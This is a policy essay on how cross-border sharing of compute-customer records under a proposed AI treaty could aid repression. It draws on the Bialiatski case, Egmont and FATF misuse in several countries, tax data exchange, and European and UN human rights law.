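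On June 21, Lithuania's foreign ministry asked the justice ministry to stop, reportedly after a warning from the United States. Lithuanian officials also told Bialiatski what had happened, and a deputy foreign minister later said that Bialiatski could have stayed in Lithuania and sought asylum. Police arrested him in Minsk on August 4.

Belarus accused Bialiatski of hiding income from the tax authorities. Its government told the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention that at least €295,733 had entered the Lithuanian account and €335,787 the Polish one, about €630,000 in total (see the group's opinion, *Aleksandr Viktorovich Bialatski v. Belarus*, 2012). Bialiatski replied that the money belonged to Viasna and paid for its work. On November 24 a court sentenced him to four and a half years in a high-security prison colony, ordered his property confiscated and told him to pay about $95,000.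 Supporters raised the whole sum before his appeal, but the appeal court upheld the sentence.

The authorities also moved to confiscate the apartment that Viasna used as its office, and Stefanovich was fined about €2,000, according to 15min's *EUobserver* (2012). Bialiatski won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2022, while imprisoned again, and was free by April 2026.

Lithuania tried to withdraw the information it had given Belarus, but the court still convicted Bialiatski. Viasna's *Belarusian authorities had no right to prosecute Byalyatski on basis of information* reports that Lithuania's justice minister said the country had annulled the data when the trial began and that Belarus had no right to prosecute him with it.

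### Which channel carried the data

Reimer writes that Lithuanian and Polish authorities gave the data to Belarus's FIU, and uses the case to show how governments can abuse exchanges between FIUs. The primary sources suggest that the data was instead shared through legal assistance, the system of treaties under which one country's prosecutors or courts obtain evidence from another.

Belarus told the UN panel that its financial police received the Lithuanian figures on April 4, 2011, through the two countries' justice ministries. In Poland, a spokesman for the Prosecutor General said his office had carried out "a request for legal assistance", according to the Human Rights House Foundation's *Prosecution service have disclosed information about Ales Belyatsky*. Belarus instead named Poland's justice ministry as its source, but both bodies may have handled the request. Lithuania suspended legal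 assistance under its treaty with Belarus after the arrest, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of Lithuania Ambassador in Minsk apologized the spouse* (2011). None of these sources mentions an FIU.

The confusion is understandable. According to The Moscow Times' *Red-Faced Poland Apologizes for Exposing Belarussian Activist* (2011), Poland's foreign ministry blamed Belarus for exploiting agreements on financial transfers that were meant to stop terrorism and crime, a description that sounds like FIU exchange. Belarus's FIU and its financial police are also both part of the State Control Committee.

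The case is therefore not evidence that Egmont's rules failed. Without it, Reimer's argument about FIU exchange rests mostly on a warning about Georgia and on general reasoning. Still, the correction offers little reassurance to anyone designing a compute agreement, because the Lithuanian data passed through two ministries, a bank that objected and a judge, and FIU exchange normally has fewer checks.

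Lithuania's deputy justice minister said the ministry could have refused the request and would have done so, but nobody recognized Bialiatski's name, according to Euroradio's *Lithuanian Ministry of Justice*. If so, the ministry could hardly have warned the judge. The Polish prosecutors' spokesman likewise said nothing in the request suggested a political target. Under its 1994 treaty with Belarus, Poland could refuse help that conflicted with basic principles of Polish law, but prosecutors would have needed a reason to consider refusing.

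Poland's foreign ministry said it had warned the Prosecutor General's office not to hand over any details. Lithuania's foreign ministry said in *Lithuanian Foreign Ministry consistently supports efforts to ensure human rights in Belarus* that it had often advised other institutions not to give Belarus information it could use against civil society. Officials who didn't recognize one of Belarus's best-known activists made the decision, and those who understood the country could only give advice.

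The volume of requests is a poor excuse for not checking the names in them. Lithuania sent Belarus information on more than 500 criminal suspects a year, but Tracevskis cites a magazine's finding that only eight of Belarus's requests in 2011 had concerned financial data. An official could have looked up the names in those eight requests in an afternoon. Spelling would have been a minor obstacle. English-language sources write the surname as Bialiatski, Byalyatski, Belyatsky and Bialatski, and a list of protected people would need to include all of these.

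An official could also have questioned the request without knowing who Bialiatski was. According to KHPG's *Ales Bialiatski sentenced to 4.5 years* (2011), his lawyer argued that the treaty gave no ground for handing over the documents because Belarus had sent its requests before it opened criminal proceedings. Belarus's own dates support him on the timing, since it asked Lithuania in February and opened the case on August 4, the day of the arrest.

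The head of the Lithuanian ministry's international law department resigned afterwards, and Poland fired two people in the Prosecutor General's office, according to RFE/RL's *Poland Fires Officials Over Belarus Info Leak*. These departures may have made their successors more careful, but Poland had already released data on several other Belarusian activists.

### Colombia's suspension and why it was unusual

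In September 2024 Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly read out information that Colombia's FIU had received in confidence from another Egmont member. According to The Scottish Farmer's *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombian access*, the document suggested that the previous government had paid an Israeli company $11 million in 2021 for Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. Later that month Franków-Jaśkiewicz (2024) announced in *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia* that the members had suspended the Colombian unit's access to the secure network.

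The suspension seems to have had an effect. Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026), an April decree, lets UIAF share information from abroad only with recipients the sender has authorized. If another agency wants the information, even for national security, UIAF must ask the sender and wait for approval. In July 2026, UIAF listed completing an action plan for access to the network among the year's achievements.

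But other members learned of this breach because a president announced it. If Colombian police had quietly used the same document to identify a journalist's source, the FIU that supplied it would probably never have known. Under the Egmont principles, the receiving FIU should report back on how it used information, but only if the sender asks and only "whenever possible". The confidentiality rule also applies regardless of who benefits from the secrecy. Here it led to punishment for disclosing a possible spyware purchase, which Colombians had good reason to want to know about.

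Reimer calls suspensions rare, which the charter partly explains. Members decide by consensus and must give due consideration to any substantiated objection. They have until November 2028 to put the charter's latest revisions into practice, and those making an effort to do so face no sanctions over these provisions before then. As at Interpol, when a member is suspended, the others also lose its help against ordinary criminals. Human rights groups cannot attend as observers to press for action, because observers must be governmental or intergovernmental. An exile who suspects misuse would have to persuade an FIU or an observer such as the World Bank to raise it.

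Russia's FIU has also lost its access after a drawn-out process, according to *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*, a trade report copied by the consultancy Comsure. The report could not establish which events led to the decision. The suspension did not completely isolate the Russian unit. Reimer reports that it keeps a public list of "terrorists and extremists" that includes many human rights defenders. Companies that sell customer-screening databases copy such lists, and banks abroad then close the accounts of people on them. Turkish lists work the same way. Two lawyers surveyed 34 Turks abroad whom Turkey had named in terrorism-related asset freezes, and respondents reported closed accounts, refused applications and canceled credit.

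Compute providers would probably buy the same databases if a KYC rule required them to screen customers. A Russian exile could then lose access to rented chips in Toronto without Russia making any request or receiving any data.

Egmont's confidentiality rules also do little to protect people if the FIU itself is persecuting them. The Egmont Group's chair has acknowledged allegations that FIUs used their powers to restrict or coerce civil society groups in their own countries, and said the association does not condone this. Such an FIU could follow the storage rules, pass nothing on without permission, and still use a foreign bank record against a critic.

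### Requests that would comply with the rules

Reimer's study draws on 17 interviews and a survey of civil society groups in Central and Eastern Europe, the Western Balkans and Central Asia. It can show how abuse might work but not how common it is. One interviewee, an expert on legal cooperation in the EU, said that governments with strong courts usually assume a partner's request is legitimate, because the system depends on trust. Checking each request for political motives would take time that investigators would rather spend pursuing criminals.

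According to Reimer's summary, UN guidance from November 2025 on human rights and terrorist financing warns that closer cooperation raises the risk of abuse because some countries have much weaker human rights safeguards than others. The guidance also notes that FIUs may obtain financial data without a judge's involvement, and that many countries exempt the agencies that hold it from privacy law.

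Georgia could become a test of these limits. In March 2026 its parliament widened the range of foreign grants that need government approval. The law now covers organizations and citizens abroad who work substantively on Georgian issues. Parliament also made it an aggravating circumstance to launder money for political activity related to Georgia. If an exiled Georgian group in Vilnius accepted a grant from a Dutch foundation without seeking Georgian government approval, Georgia could treat this as a violation of the grants law, open a money-laundering case and ask Lithuania's FIU for the group's account records. Georgian civil society leaders told Reimer that they expect requests like this soon, though he reports none so far.

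Lithuania would have grounds for caution, since receiving a foundation grant isn't a crime there. If the request described the underlying offense accurately, an attentive official could refuse consent to onward use because the matter fell outside Lithuania's money-laundering law. If it mentioned only "laundering of funds from an unlawful source", the official might see nothing unusual. Reimer wants the Egmont Group to develop a protocol for filtering out political requests.

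A compute agreement would have the same weakness if each member could define the offenses that justify a request. State A could make it a crime for its citizens to train AI models abroad without a license, and then ask for an exile's customer record to enforce what looks like an AI safety law. Purpose limitation would not prevent this, because A would be using the record for its stated purpose.

### What tax authorities check before sending data

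Tax authorities exchange far more data than FIUs, and do it automatically. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in 2014, banks in more than 100 countries and territories identify customers who are tax residents elsewhere. Each year they report these customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers, balances and income to their own tax authority, which sends the data to the customer's country of residence.

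Before a country can receive data, experts from other countries' tax authorities assess whether it can keep the data confidential. They work through the Global Forum, an international body that monitors the exchange. They check whether the law enforces secrecy and limits how officials may use the data, whether the tax authority manages security properly (for example by vetting staff, restricting access and logging searches), and whether it can detect and punish breaches. A country that fails must usually still send data, but it receives none until it corrects the problems.

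Egmont has nothing quite like this. Its members must meet standards to join, and an FIU may refuse to share information with a partner that can't protect it, but each FIU has to judge that for itself.

The tax assessment doesn't cover whether a government persecutes its critics. China has received data under the standard since 2018, and an efficient authoritarian state may well pass more easily than a poor democracy with old computers. Passing also doesn't guarantee that data will be secure. In 2019 hackers stole data on about five million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, including some that other countries had sent. Partners suspended deliveries to Bulgaria, but this couldn't protect the data they had already sent.

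Tax law gives individuals some protection. The OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty says that a state may refuse information on public policy grounds in extreme cases, such as an investigation motivated by political, racial or religious persecution. This exception is more explicit than anything in the Egmont principles, but it is designed for individual requests. When states exchange records automatically in bulk, no official reads each one, so a dissident's record can be sent without anyone considering whether to refuse.

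Automatic exchange would have made things worse for Bialiatski. He lived in Minsk and was a tax resident there, so if Belarus had been a partner, both banks would have reported his accounts every year. Belarus would not have needed a KGB note to know what to ask for. It could also have used the data to prosecute him for tax evasion without breaking the rules, which allow countries to use the data for tax purposes.

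An exile who has settled abroad is better off under this system, because the data goes to the customer's country of residence, regardless of citizenship. An engineer who fled A for B and banks in B would not be reported to A unless the bank took an old address or telephone number in A as a sign that the engineer still lived there. A simple rule that compute records go only to the customer's country of residence would keep most exiles' records from the governments they fled, but it would not protect a dissident who still lives in A and rents a server in B.

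### Which limits act before the data leave

| Limit | When it acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Specific request with a stated reason | Before | An official who can recognize a false or incomplete reason |
| Right to refuse | Before | Advice from people who know the requesting country |
| Objection by the bank, with a court ruling | Before | A judge who knows who the customer is |
| Assessment of the receiving state | Before, for all its requests at once | What the assessors look for |
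| Consent to onward use | After the first office has the data | That office's willingness to ask and to accept a refusal |
| Purpose limitation and confidentiality | After | Someone outside finding out about a breach |
| Annulment by the sender | After | A court in the receiving state that respects it |
| Suspension | After | A visible breach and agreement among the members |

Limits that take effect only after data has been shared work best against careless governments that want to keep receiving it. Colombia appears to have been such a government, and it changed its rules. These limits are nearly useless against a government that wants one particular file, because it gets the file before any sanction can begin. Lithuania stopped giving Belarus legal assistance, but Belarus had already obtained the evidence it used to imprison Bialiatski.

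Earlier checks failed in his case too, but Lithuania and Poland could have fixed the flaws by giving their foreign ministries a veto, requiring proof that a criminal case existed, and searching for his name. With few reportable customers, a compute agreement could apply these checks to every request. They would slow down answers, which would matter if a regulator were trying to stop a dangerous training run already under way.

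Tax exchange also gives customers a chance to act before their data is sent. In the European Union, banks must tell individual customers that they are going to report them, early enough for the customers to exercise their data protection rights. Swiss law also lets a person contest a transfer that would cause them unreasonable harm because the receiving state lacks the rule of law. Bialiatski would have recognized the purpose of Belarus's request immediately, but nobody asked him until the first data had been sent. FIUs can't give customers this chance because they have to keep their inquiries secret from suspects, but a compute agreement would rarely need such secrecy.

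## Would a common standard legitimize surveillance of compute users?

A compute agreement could harm people even if no customer record ever crossed a border. A government that wants to watch its own citizens' computing could point to the agreement and say that the rest of the world expects it to. The argument runs as follows:

1. An international standard requires states to make compute providers identify their customers.
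2. Some governments cite the standard to justify powers wider than it requires.
3. Courts, foreign governments and human rights groups find those powers harder to criticize, because they appear to fulfil an international obligation.
4. Surveillance of compute users therefore grows beyond what the standard required.

The first premise is true of any KYC treaty by definition. The next two are claims about how people behave, and the conclusion also assumes that the government would not have taken the same powers anyway.

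Anti-money-laundering rules, the model for know-your-customer rules for compute, offer the best test of whether a common standard legitimizes surveillance. The Financial Action Task Force has promoted them for more than thirty years, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, so hardly any are left for comparison. The evidence has to come from individual cases, and most of these were collected by civil society groups that opposed the laws.

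### Laws that cite the standard

In April 2025 Slovakia's parliament passed a law requiring non-governmental organizations (NGOs) with an annual income above €35,000 to publish a report naming everyone who had given them more than €5,000 that year. The Constitutional Court of Slovakia struck the law down in *Transparentnosť mimovládnych organizácií* (2025). According to the ruling, the government defended the law by saying that it carried out recommendations from FATF and the OECD. The government also said that MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe committee that assesses countries against FATF's standards, had found systemic gaps in how Slovakia regulated NGO funding.

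The government itself says the recommendations let a state require annual financial statements and transaction records. The law went further and put donors' names in a public register, which is the kind of step the second premise describes.

Parts of the law resemble proposals for compute rules. The government defended the law's thresholds by saying that the reporting duty would affect at most 5 percent of organizations. To stop an NGO from splitting itself up to stay below €35,000, the law added together the incomes of organizations with the same legal representative. A compute rule would need a similar provision to stop developers from splitting their training runs to stay below its threshold.

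But the government's main stated aim for the law was transparency in public life, and money laundering was a secondary argument. It warned that oligarchs or foreign governments could use NGOs to influence politics. The government would probably have wanted much the same law if FATF had never existed.

The same seems true of Republika Srpska, the Serb-majority entity within Bosnia and Herzegovina, which adopted a law on "agents of foreign influence" in February 2025. Reimer reports that civil society groups complained to MONEYVAL in 2023 that the authorities were using anti-money-laundering rules to justify the draft, which went well beyond those rules. Helsinki Citizens' Assembly Banja Luka's *The Constitutional Court of BiH has invalidated the Law on a Special Register* reports that Bosnia's Constitutional Court found the law almost identical in content to Russia's foreign agents law. The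 government took its model from Russia, not FATF, though FATF may have given it a more respectable reason to offer in public.

Courts stopped both laws. Bosnia's court annulled the Republika Srpska law from the start, partly because its vague ban on "political activity" let the authorities treat anything an NGO did as forbidden. Slovakia's court ruled the Slovak law unconstitutional in December 2025, seven months before the first donor lists were due, and the law lapsed in 2026 after parliament failed to amend it (Ščepánová, *NGO Law Ruled Unconstitutional Expires*).

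The Slovak court's reasoning would help compute customers less than it helped donors. The judges held that a general wish for transparency does not justify publishing donors' names when the state could use a milder method, such as disclosing the data only to the competent authorities. A confidential register of compute customers would already limit disclosure in this way.

### Institutions put to repressive use

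In Serbia, the problem was the competent authority itself, the country's financial intelligence unit (the Administration for the Prevention of Money Laundering). On July 13, 2020, it asked every commercial bank for information on 57 NGOs, media outlets and individuals. Civic Initiatives, one of the NGOs, describes the case in its *Backgrounder on the case of “The List”*. The unit asked for every transaction on the targets' accounts since January 2019, including who paid whom, and asked about safe-deposit boxes. The targets included investigative journalists, human rights lawyers, groups that document war crimes, and a film company.

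They found out two weeks later from a leak to a television station. When they asked their banks, the banks replied that the law forbade them to say whether they had received such a request.

Serbian law allowed these requests only where there were grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. According to a news report from the time, *Serbia Launches Probe Into Media, Rights Groups Over Terror Financing, Money Laundering*, the stated purpose of the request was to determine whether the targets had any connection to either. That October the unit's acting director, Željko Radovanović, said publicly that it did not suspect any of them. He said it was studying the nonprofit sector and had no other way to collect information about donations, but the government had not tried asking the NGOs. The government later told UN experts that it had also hoped to identify trustworthy NGOs as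 partners against money laundering.

In a letter to MONEYVAL and FATF, Civic Initiatives (2026) says that someone leaked the data within about a year and that a pro-government tabloid used it in a smear campaign. The authorities dismissed the NGOs' criminal complaint. In August 2024, during environmental protests, a pro-government television channel showed financial records of 39 NGOs, including salaries and some of the material from 2020.

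Reimer distinguishes governments that use FATF's standards as a pretext from those that use the institutions behind the standards, such as financial intelligence units, for repression. He considers the second kind of abuse rarer but potentially more worrying. Serbia's case supports him, because the standard provided the power as well as the pretext. FATF requires every country to have a unit that can demand further information from banks. To meet its FATF obligations, Serbia passed a law in 2017 that its unit later invoked. Slovakia's government could have written its law without FATF, but Serbia's would have needed another way to get information on 57 sets of bank accounts.

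A bill introduced in Hungary's parliament in May 2025 would have required banks to look for foreign money in NGOs' accounts and to treat senior NGO staff as "politically exposed persons". Anti-money-laundering rules created this category for people such as politicians and heads of state-owned companies, whose access to public resources makes corruption more likely. Banks have to examine these people's personal finances more closely than other customers'. A KYC rule for compute would probably have a category of high-risk customers too, and a government could put human rights groups in it.

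The Hungarian banking association objected that banks could not comply, that new systems would cost a great deal, and that worried customers would move their savings abroad. The governing party postponed the vote that June. Compute providers might resist a similar demand for the same commercial reasons. But their argument about cost would be weaker once a treaty had made them verify customers and keep records, because searching those records for one more name costs almost nothing.

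### Did the standard protect Serbia from criticism?

UN experts accused the Serbian government of misusing the law to intimidate civil society, and the European Commission raised the case in its report on Serbia's progress toward EU membership.

The Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Strong statement from FATF and MONEYVAL on States misusing AML/CFT Standards* quotes a letter in which FATF called it "categorically unacceptable" to use its measures to oppress human rights under the pretext of counterterrorism. FATF added that assessors would mark a country down if they found such misuse. According to Civic Initiatives, FATF also found that a financial intelligence unit has no power to make indiscriminate requests to banks for a general study. At MONEYVAL's *61st Plenary Meeting* (2021), members heard Serbia's explanation, restated that limit and called on all countries not to use FATF's rules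 to suppress legitimate civil society.

The third premise is therefore false in its simple form. The standard made Serbia's request easier to criticize, because critics could show that the request broke a rule Serbia had accepted, and the body that wrote the rule agreed. Under a purely national surveillance law, Serbia could have replied that its security was a domestic matter.

The criticism achieved little. MONEYVAL's plenary imposed no penalty on Serbia in 2021. According to a report published by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, Radovanović began writing to every bank again on December 31, 2024, this time about the personal accounts of five activists, in letters marked "strictly confidential". Serbia told MONEYVAL's assessors that these inquiries were part of a preliminary investigation prompted by another country's official statements about misuse of its aid. The assessors said in their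 2025 evaluation that they had seen no similar cases since and had too little reason to believe such requests would become systematic.

Civic Initiatives replied that the statements by President Trump and other US officials date from February 2025, after the requests. If so, Serbia's explanation can't be true. Civic Initiatives also said that four of the five activists belonged to groups that had received no American aid, or none for more than ten years.

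The evaluation suggests revising the third premise to say that a mild assessment by the body that monitors a standard may weaken critics, even though citing the standard does not silence them. Serbia can now answer complaints by quoting an international committee. Reimer adds that domestic NGOs that oppose a law justified as a way to fight money laundering risk looking as if they have something to hide, because that aim is legitimate.

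Other financial intelligence units besides Serbia's have faced such accusations. In response, the Egmont Group's chair, Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, said that any such misuse would violate international standards and could be a sign of political interference. She urged countries to protect their units' independence. That diagnosis is plausible, since a unit that can refuse its own government is much less useful for repression. But Verbeek-Kusters did not name any country or announce any sanctions.

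### How FATF corrected its rule on nonprofits

FATF has gone further and rewritten one of its rules. Recommendation 8, which dates from the weeks after the September 11, 2001 attacks, asks countries to prevent terrorists from raising money through nonprofit organizations, but many countries used it to burden the whole sector. In 2021 FATF began to study the unintended consequences of its standards, and in November 2023 it released a new text that it said would address this misapplication (FATF 2023). When its members approved the change, they acknowledged a "chilling effect" on legitimate charitable work (quoted by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF).

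The revised rule applies only to organizations that meet FATF's definition of a nonprofit, and it requires measures proportionate to the risk they face. It also clarifies that countries need not make nonprofits report to the authorities or run identity checks, as banks must. FATF released the rule with *Best Practices on Combating the Abuse of Non-Profit Organisations*, its first such paper to include examples of what not to do.

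A standard can be corrected, but this correction took 22 years, and FATF concedes that serious issues had remained after earlier attempts. The Charity & Security Network (2024), an American coalition of nonprofits, welcomed the draft revision but predicted that it would not end misapplication. Misapplication has continued since the revision, with the Slovak and Republika Srpska laws, the Hungarian bill and Serbia's requests about the five activists.

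In another example, Zimbabwe's government said it needed a law controlling "private voluntary organisations" to comply with FATF. Reimer says appeals to the World Bank helped delay the bill until it lapsed at the end of the parliament's term. But the government introduced a new version in 2024, and the president signed it in April 2025.

FATF's rules mostly set a minimum, so a government that does far more can still say it complies. The 2023 correction also states what countries don't have to do. A compute treaty could go further and set a maximum from the start, for example by forbidding members to cite it as grounds for identifying customers below the threshold. This would not stop a determined government, but its critics could quote the treaty immediately, whereas critics had to wait two decades for such a text from FATF.

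### Where a compute standard would make a difference

China and Russia introduced their identification laws without any compute treaty, so a treaty might change little there. This is the best reason to think the legitimization argument is exaggerated. Chinese and Russian officials might cite a treaty when democracies criticize those laws, but that criticism has had no visible effect so far.

A treaty would matter more in countries that have no such law yet and whose courts rarely overrule the government. Suppose the largest provider in one of these countries has 200 H100s. A single customer using all of them would need about two months to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a rule limited to that threshold would apply to almost nobody. The government could still make every hosting company verify every customer, arguing that it can't otherwise tell which ones are large.

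Pressure from assessors could push even a well-meaning government the same way. In 2016 MONEYVAL criticized Serbia for controlling NGO funding too loosely. Serbia passed its new law the next year, but FATF still put it on the grey list in 2018. A country in that position has reason to err on the side of excessive controls. An AI treaty would give its members the same incentive if it punished weak identification rules, perhaps by restricting access to chips, but not excessive ones.

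An agreement to share customer records could also make it harder for providers to refuse foreign requests. A cloud company in Toronto can now refuse the Chinese police because they have no authority in Canada. If both countries had joined such an agreement, the police could present their request as a matter of treaty compliance. Canada's government might then take the company to court for refusing, as Lithuania's government did with the bank that withheld Ales Bialiatski's records. Governments will also be able to cite the UN cybercrime convention when they want data from abroad, so a compute treaty would not be the only source of such pressure. Common identification rules with no duty to share data would create much less of it.

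The argument therefore holds for only some countries. The total amount of surveillance a treaty would add is unknown, because it depends on which governments join and how the treaty treats those that overreach.

### Would having no agreement be worse?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse their draft treaty, but they think the race toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They expect that a private company will probably build it with little public oversight, and that there would be few ways to stop the handful of people in control from making their power permanent. They argue that a treaty preventing this would give societies time to set up institutions that could govern the technology.

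They also argue that many of the necessary powers already exist. The US government conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. This argument has the same limit as the point about China and Russia, because a global treaty would also give such powers to countries that don't have them.

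The comparison has force, because even a modest chance that a handful of people could gain permanent control over everyone else would outweigh a good deal of harassment of compute users. But this danger arises only if someone builds a superintelligence that does what its owners want, and Scher and colleagues think AI developers are not on track to do so. They consider human extinction a more likely result of the race than a permanent dictatorship. That strengthens their case for a treaty, but the case then rests mainly on extinction and much less on authoritarianism.

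Scher and colleagues also leave their safeguards underdeveloped. They don't explain how multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency would restrain a government at home, and they want changes to the agreement to require only a small number of parties. The halt could last for decades, and so could the domestic powers that governments adopt to enforce it.

Even if Scher and colleagues are right about the race, they compare a treaty with no treaty, which doesn't settle whether a treaty should make states share customers' names. To justify sharing names, its supporters would have to show that a treaty requiring it would prevent dangerous training runs much better than one that didn't. Scher and colleagues don't attempt this, and their own design has no register of compute customers, which gives some reason to doubt that sharing names would help that much. Someone could accept everything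 they say about the dangers of superintelligence, support their treaty for that reason, and still oppose giving any state a list of who rents chips in another.

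## What does human rights law allow states to share?

Human rights law allows states to share customer records under certain conditions. Whether a sharing scheme meets them depends on whose records it covers, which governments receive the records and what those governments may then do with them. A government that signs a treaty requiring it to share records keeps its existing human rights duties, so it could breach human rights law by complying with the treaty.

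### The tests in the international covenant

The main global source of law here is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, which protects everyone against "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with their privacy. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, describes how UN bodies apply those words. A law must specify in detail when officials may interfere (legality), and the interference must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, and be the least intrusive option available. A treaty clause that let members share customers' names "for AI safety" would probably fail on legality, since no customer could foresee what it covered. A clause that listed the data fields, the threshold for sharing and the receiving offices could pass.

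The High Commissioner treats even the collection of identity data as an interference, because people lose some control over information that could put their privacy at risk. A compute scheme would therefore have to pass the tests both when a provider records a customer's name and when a regulator sends it abroad.

Article 19 protects freedom of expression across borders, which matters to an exile newspaper that rents a relay for its readers. States may restrict expression only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, applied these limits to anonymity in a 2015 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He took "necessary" to mean more than useful, reasonable or desirable. Writing about encryption, he argued that restricting huge numbers of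 people without a case-by-case assessment would almost certainly be disproportionate. The Internet Society's *Strong Support From The UN Special Rapporteur David Kaye For Anonymity* (2015) quotes his call for states not to make identification a condition for using online services. A KYC rule for every cloud account would go against this advice.

A rapporteur's advice doesn't bind states, and the European Court of Human Rights has been more lenient. In *Breyer v Germany* (2020), it upheld a German law that makes mobile phone companies record the name, address and date of birth of anyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. The court found the interference with privacy fairly limited and pointed to legal limits on access. A national rule identifying all cloud customers might be upheld for the same reasons. But the authorities with access in *Breyer* were German, so the judgment gives little support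 to sharing such records with foreign police.

### Which states the covenant binds

The covenant had 168 parties when Kaye wrote, including Russia, Belarus and Iran, so ratification is a poor guide to how a government will treat customer records. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. As Kaye explained, such a state must still respect the treaty's object and purpose, which is a much weaker duty than complying with each article.

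For an exile, the duties of the sending state matter more than those of the receiving state. Canada has ratified, so it can't excuse a disclosure to China on the grounds that China hasn't. The High Commissioner also argues that a state with regulatory power over a cloud provider must protect the human rights of people whose data the state uses, even if they live elsewhere.

The United States has long rejected this reading, holding that the covenant protects only people within a state's own territory. On that view, a Russian exile in Paris who rents a server from a company in Virginia has no claim under the covenant if the US government shares the rental record with another state. The disagreement affects a large part of the market. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo 2024) reports that three American companies hold about two-thirds of the world market for rented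 cloud infrastructure.

The High Commissioner says that data sent abroad should keep at least the protection that international human rights law requires, and that an independent body, preferably a court, should approve intelligence sharing in advance. Privacy International's *Minimum safeguards on intelligence sharing required under international human rights law* (2019) argues that sharing needs a public and precise legal basis, but that most governments share intelligence without laws to govern it.

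### What European courts require before data leave

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, a May 2021 judgment on mass interception, the European Court of Human Rights set conditions for passing intercepted material to a foreign state. National law must clearly set out when a transfer may happen. The receiving state must have safeguards that can prevent abuse, and it must store the material securely and restrict onward disclosure. Confidential journalistic material needs extra protection, and an independent body must supervise the transfers. But the receiving state need not protect data as well as the sender does, and the sender need not obtain an assurance before every transfer.

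In *Centrum för rättvisa v Sweden*, the court found a violation partly because Swedish law didn't require anyone to consider the individual's privacy before intelligence was shared with a foreign partner. A compute registry that member states could search freely would have the same defect, because nobody would consider the customer's privacy before another state saw the data.

Both cases concerned communications, which reveal more than a billing address, so the court might require fewer safeguards for customer records. It would still require some, since in *Benedik v Slovenia* (2018) it found a violation where police had identified the subscriber behind an IP address without a court order.

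The EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg is stricter, and its Opinion 1/15 (2017) is probably the closest judicial precedent for a compute registry. It concerned a draft treaty under which airlines would send Canada the records of all passengers flying there from the EU, including names, itineraries and payment details. The court ruled that the EU could not conclude the treaty as drafted, even though Canada was a democracy with privacy laws. It accepted that Canada could screen everyone before arrival, but objected to other parts of the draft, such as the transfer of sensitive data and the storage of records on travelers who had left Canada without giving any sign of being a risk. It also wanted a court or independent body to approve most uses of the data during a passenger's stay, and passengers to be told their data had been used once telling them would no longer harm an investigation. Canada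 could pass records only to countries that had an equivalent agreement with the EU or whose data protection the EU had formally approved.

In *Schrems II* (2020), the same court held that personal data leaving the EU must have protection "essentially equivalent" to that inside it. It struck down the main arrangement for transfers to the United States because American surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no adequate way to challenge them. The EU approved a replacement in 2023 after the United States created a new complaints system. China and Russia seem unlikely to meet this standard, given that the United States failed to meet it in 2020.

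EU law also gives providers a defense against direct demands from foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's or authority's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A cloud company in Frankfurt can cite this rule if a Chinese regulator demands a customer's personal data. A compute treaty could be such an agreement, which would remove the defense, although the GDPR's other conditions for transfers would still apply. If the EU wanted to join, any member government could first ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the treaty was lawful, as the European Parliament did with the passenger agreement.

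There is a separate precedent for the ownership field in a customer record. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. The European Commission had defended open access partly because it was hard to define who had a legitimate interest in the data, but the court held that this difficulty couldn't justify giving everyone access. The court left access for authorities in place, so the judgment bars a public compute register but doesn't settle whether foreign regulators may see a confidential one.

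### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a global treaty for obtaining customer records across borders in December 2024, but it isn't yet in force. According to the text in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), members must outlaw acts such as hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child abuse material. But they must also help each other collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. That definition would cover the charge that put Shi Tao in prison for ten years.

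The convention's term "subscriber information" covers a customer's identity, address, telephone number and payment details, which is much of what a compute KYC rule would collect. A company that only rents out chips might argue that it isn't a "service provider", because the definition centers on communications services. This would not help its customers much, because members must also be able to order anyone in their territory to hand over stored data.

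Suppose state A asks state B for an exile's file. A must summarize the facts and explain why it wants the file. B may refuse if the conduct isn't a crime under B's law, or if helping would harm B's security or other essential interests. B also need not help if it has "substantial grounds for believing" that A wants to punish the person for political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. The Egmont Group's rules for financial intelligence units contain no such clause. If B does send the file, A needs B's consent to use it in a different case or to pass personal data to a third country.

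These protections have gaps:

- The persecution clause lets B refuse but does not itself require it to. B's other human rights duties might, but a government that wants to please A has room to cooperate.
- Where A and B already have a legal assistance treaty, that treaty's rules normally apply instead, and an old one may lack a persecution clause.
- A can ask B to keep the request secret, so the exile may never hear of it.
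- B can't refuse solely because a case involves taxes, or on the ground of bank secrecy. An official who failed to recognize Ales Bialiatski's name would have had little reason to reject Belarus's tax inquiry under this treaty either.

Civil society groups and technology companies opposed the convention. The think tank CEPA's *UN Threatens Internet Freedom Privacy and Due Process* reports that more than 100 groups called for radical changes to the draft, and warns that authoritarian governments could label the work of journalists and security researchers a serious crime. Nick Ashton-Hart, who led an industry group's delegation at the talks, called the treaty "a secret data access system" on a Lawfare podcast. Defenders point to the offenses that negotiators kept out. According to Just Security, Russia, China, Iran and India wanted to criminalize speech deemed to promote extremism or terrorism,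 but a coalition of democracies largely determined the final text.

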